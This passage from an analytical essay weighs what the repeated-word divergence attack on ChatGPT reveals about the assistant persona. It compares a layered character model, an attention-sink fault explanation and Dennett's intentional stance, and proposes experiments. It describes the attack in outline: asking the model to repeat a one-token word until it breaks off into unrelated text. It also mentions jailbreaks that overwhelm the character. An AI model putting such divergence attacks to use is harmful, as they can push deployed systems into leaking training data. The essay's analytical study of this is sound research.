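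Kulveit's view differs from the role-play view mainly in treating the character as more than one role among many. He writes that when Claude plays Socrates, the result is still recognizably Claude. In a later review of his own post, he complains that readers reduce his model to the simulator view, and adds that characters have turned out "deeper/more unique than just any role". The study of Gemma 3 4B gives him a little support, since it found some assistant features still partly active during role-play.

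Kulveit doesn't discuss repeated words, but it's clear how his model would apply to them. He writes that the ground layer can override the character, and uses the same long prompts full of made-up dialogues as his example. He also thinks that some jailbreaks overwhelm the character with stronger patterns without eliminating it. On this reading, ChatGPT's character still exists in the weights while the model writes book reviews, and it should come back once the cues return. This fits the little evidence we have, since incomplete control by the ground layer would explain the few assistant-like replies after long repetitions.

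It's less clear that anything overwhelmed the character in the repeated-word attack. The made-up dialogues contain a strong pattern that competes with the assistant's usual behaviour, but the only pattern in a long run of "poem" is more "poem". If the ground layer had overridden the character by following that pattern, it should have kept repeating the word.

Kulveit admits that "we don't have tools to verify this type of psychological model", and that the boundaries between layers blur in practice. A more serious problem is that any layer can sometimes override another, so Kulveit's account can attribute a polite reply to the character layer and a licence agreement to the ground layer after the fact. It will remain more useful for describing a collapse than for predicting one until someone can tell which layer is in control without looking at the output.

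### A fault in attention

On a deflationary reading, the attack has nothing to do with the assistant's character. Yona and colleagues traced divergence in open models to the circuit behind attention sinks, which a long run of one token activates by mistake. The divergence also happens in base models, and in the examples they tried, editing a sink neuron stopped it. If this reading is right, the collapse doesn't show that the assistant was only weakly committed to its task.

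An attention fault is the best available explanation of why the repetition ends, because it accounts for the difference between one-token and two-token words, which none of the theories about characters does. But it doesn't settle what we can learn about the persona from the text that follows. A fault removes only some of the influences on a model, and what the model does next depends on the rest. Doctors have learned a great deal about memory and speech from brain injuries in the same way. If ChatGPT had gone on writing as a helpful assistant after its attention failed, most people would have taken this as evidence that the persona was deeply rooted, so the opposite result can't be completely irrelevant.

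The deflationary reading also depends on keeping two levels of description apart. Yona and colleagues place their work at the levels of algorithm and implementation in a scheme developed by the neuroscientist David Marr, which distinguishes what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Anyone who says a circuit fault reveals nothing about character assumes that character belongs to a higher level, which the fault doesn't affect. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) argues that these levels are not cleanly separate in language models, and that any choice of where to divide them needs an argument. The persona is a good example, because part of it is sensitivity to the chat template, which works through attention.

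The deflationary reading is also well supported only for open models like LLaMA-2, and is an educated guess for ChatGPT, the model that made the attack famous.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a defence of talking about an assistant's beliefs and aims that doesn't depend on what is inside it. We take the intentional stance towards something when we attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will do what would be rational given those. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that we can predict in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Asking what the Assistant would do is an example of this strategy.

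Dennett expected the intentional stance to fail sometimes. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he contrasts it with the physical stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up. He writes that for a computer we generally keep the physical stance for breakdowns, when the cause is easy to locate. For example, nobody uses a chess computer's strategy to explain why it doesn't respond when it is unplugged.

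Treating ChatGPT as a helpful person explains only some of its responses to the repeated-word attack. A helpful person asked to write a word forever would either do it for as long as possible or say that it was pointless. ChatGPT did one or the other when the word had several tokens, but produced a blog about novels when the word was a single token. No belief or desire we could attribute to an assistant would explain the difference, since it doesn't depend on what the words mean or what the user wants. To predict it, we need a lower-level description in terms of tokens and attention.

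The intentional stance would be impossible to refute if every failure were described as a breakdown. It avoids that problem here because researchers have evidence of a breakdown that doesn't depend on the odd behaviour. In LLaMA-2, they found a circuit responding to the wrong input and repaired it. For ChatGPT, this evidence is indirect.

The input is also rare and artificial, which helps the defence. Hardly anybody had noticed the behaviour after months of heavy use, so asking what a helpful assistant would do remained a good way to predict ChatGPT. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that ideas like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. On this view, we shouldn't expect them to apply clearly in every possible state of the world. For example, we still attribute beliefs to people even though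 what they say under anaesthetic makes no sense.

But a person under anaesthetic has been given a drug, whereas ChatGPT was given a polite one-sentence request. Dennett writes that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires impose themselves "with great vigor" and absorb physical disturbances that might as well be random. That robustness is a large part of his case for thinking the patterns are real. The assistant's pattern absorbs spelling mistakes, changes of subject and rude users, but breaks down after a word is repeated a few hundred times. A short, simple request shouldn't be able to do this to a robust believer, so the attack somewhat weakens the case that the assistant is one.

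How much the collapse matters depends on what you think a belief is. Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes a realist view on which having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can get right or wrong. A realist would learn little from the collapse and would want to look inside the model. On the rival view, which he calls interpretationism, having a belief is more like having style or talent. An interpretationist should accept that the assistant has beliefs and aims in ordinary conversation and stops having them, or at least stops being usefully described that way, after enough copies of "poem". This is odd but not contradictory. The practical drawback is that success in ordinary conversations doesn't show where the description will fail, and nobody taking the intentional stance would have thought to check how many tokens a word has.

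### What each reading predicts

Most observations so far fit all of the readings, but the readings predict different behavior after a model diverges.

| Reading | Expected after divergence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Thin layer over a base model | The same text that the base model would write | No direct comparison for ChatGPT |
| Role-play | Text in any voice that suits the visible context | The repeated word influenced the subject, but the view doesn't explain the stop |
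| Persona selection | Mostly base-like text, perhaps with traces of the Assistant's preferences | True of some text outside chats; untested after repetition |
| Three layers | A character that is overwhelmed but still present | A few assistant-like replies, which nobody has counted |
| Fault in attention | Divergence with or without a persona, and none after a repair | Base models diverge, and the repair worked in the examples tried |
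| Intentional stance | Behaviour that only a lower-level description can predict | One-token and several-token words gave different results |

Only the readings in the last two rows have had anything close to a fair test, and both are mainly about why the model stops repeating. The others are about the text that follows, and researchers collected most of the published data on that text to find copied passages. Copying can't distinguish between these readings because they all allow for it, and because it is so rare in open models that a base model and its assistant version would both score close to zero.

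A better test would use an open model with a public base version. Researchers could give both versions the same repetition, remove the repeated words from the output, and see whether a classifier can tell which version wrote the rest. If it can't, that would support the second premise of the argument from collapse for that model. If it can, researchers would need to check whether the differences resemble the assistant or only reflect a change of subject, such as more mathematics and code.

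The coin flip would be a more sensitive test, because it can detect a preference that no reader would see. Researchers could run it on the same pair of models without any chat labels, first by itself and then after a thousand copies of "poem". If the assistant version favoured the harmless task both times, some of what post-training added would have survived the collapse. If its preference fell to the base model's even split after the repetition, that would be the first direct support for the argument from collapse.
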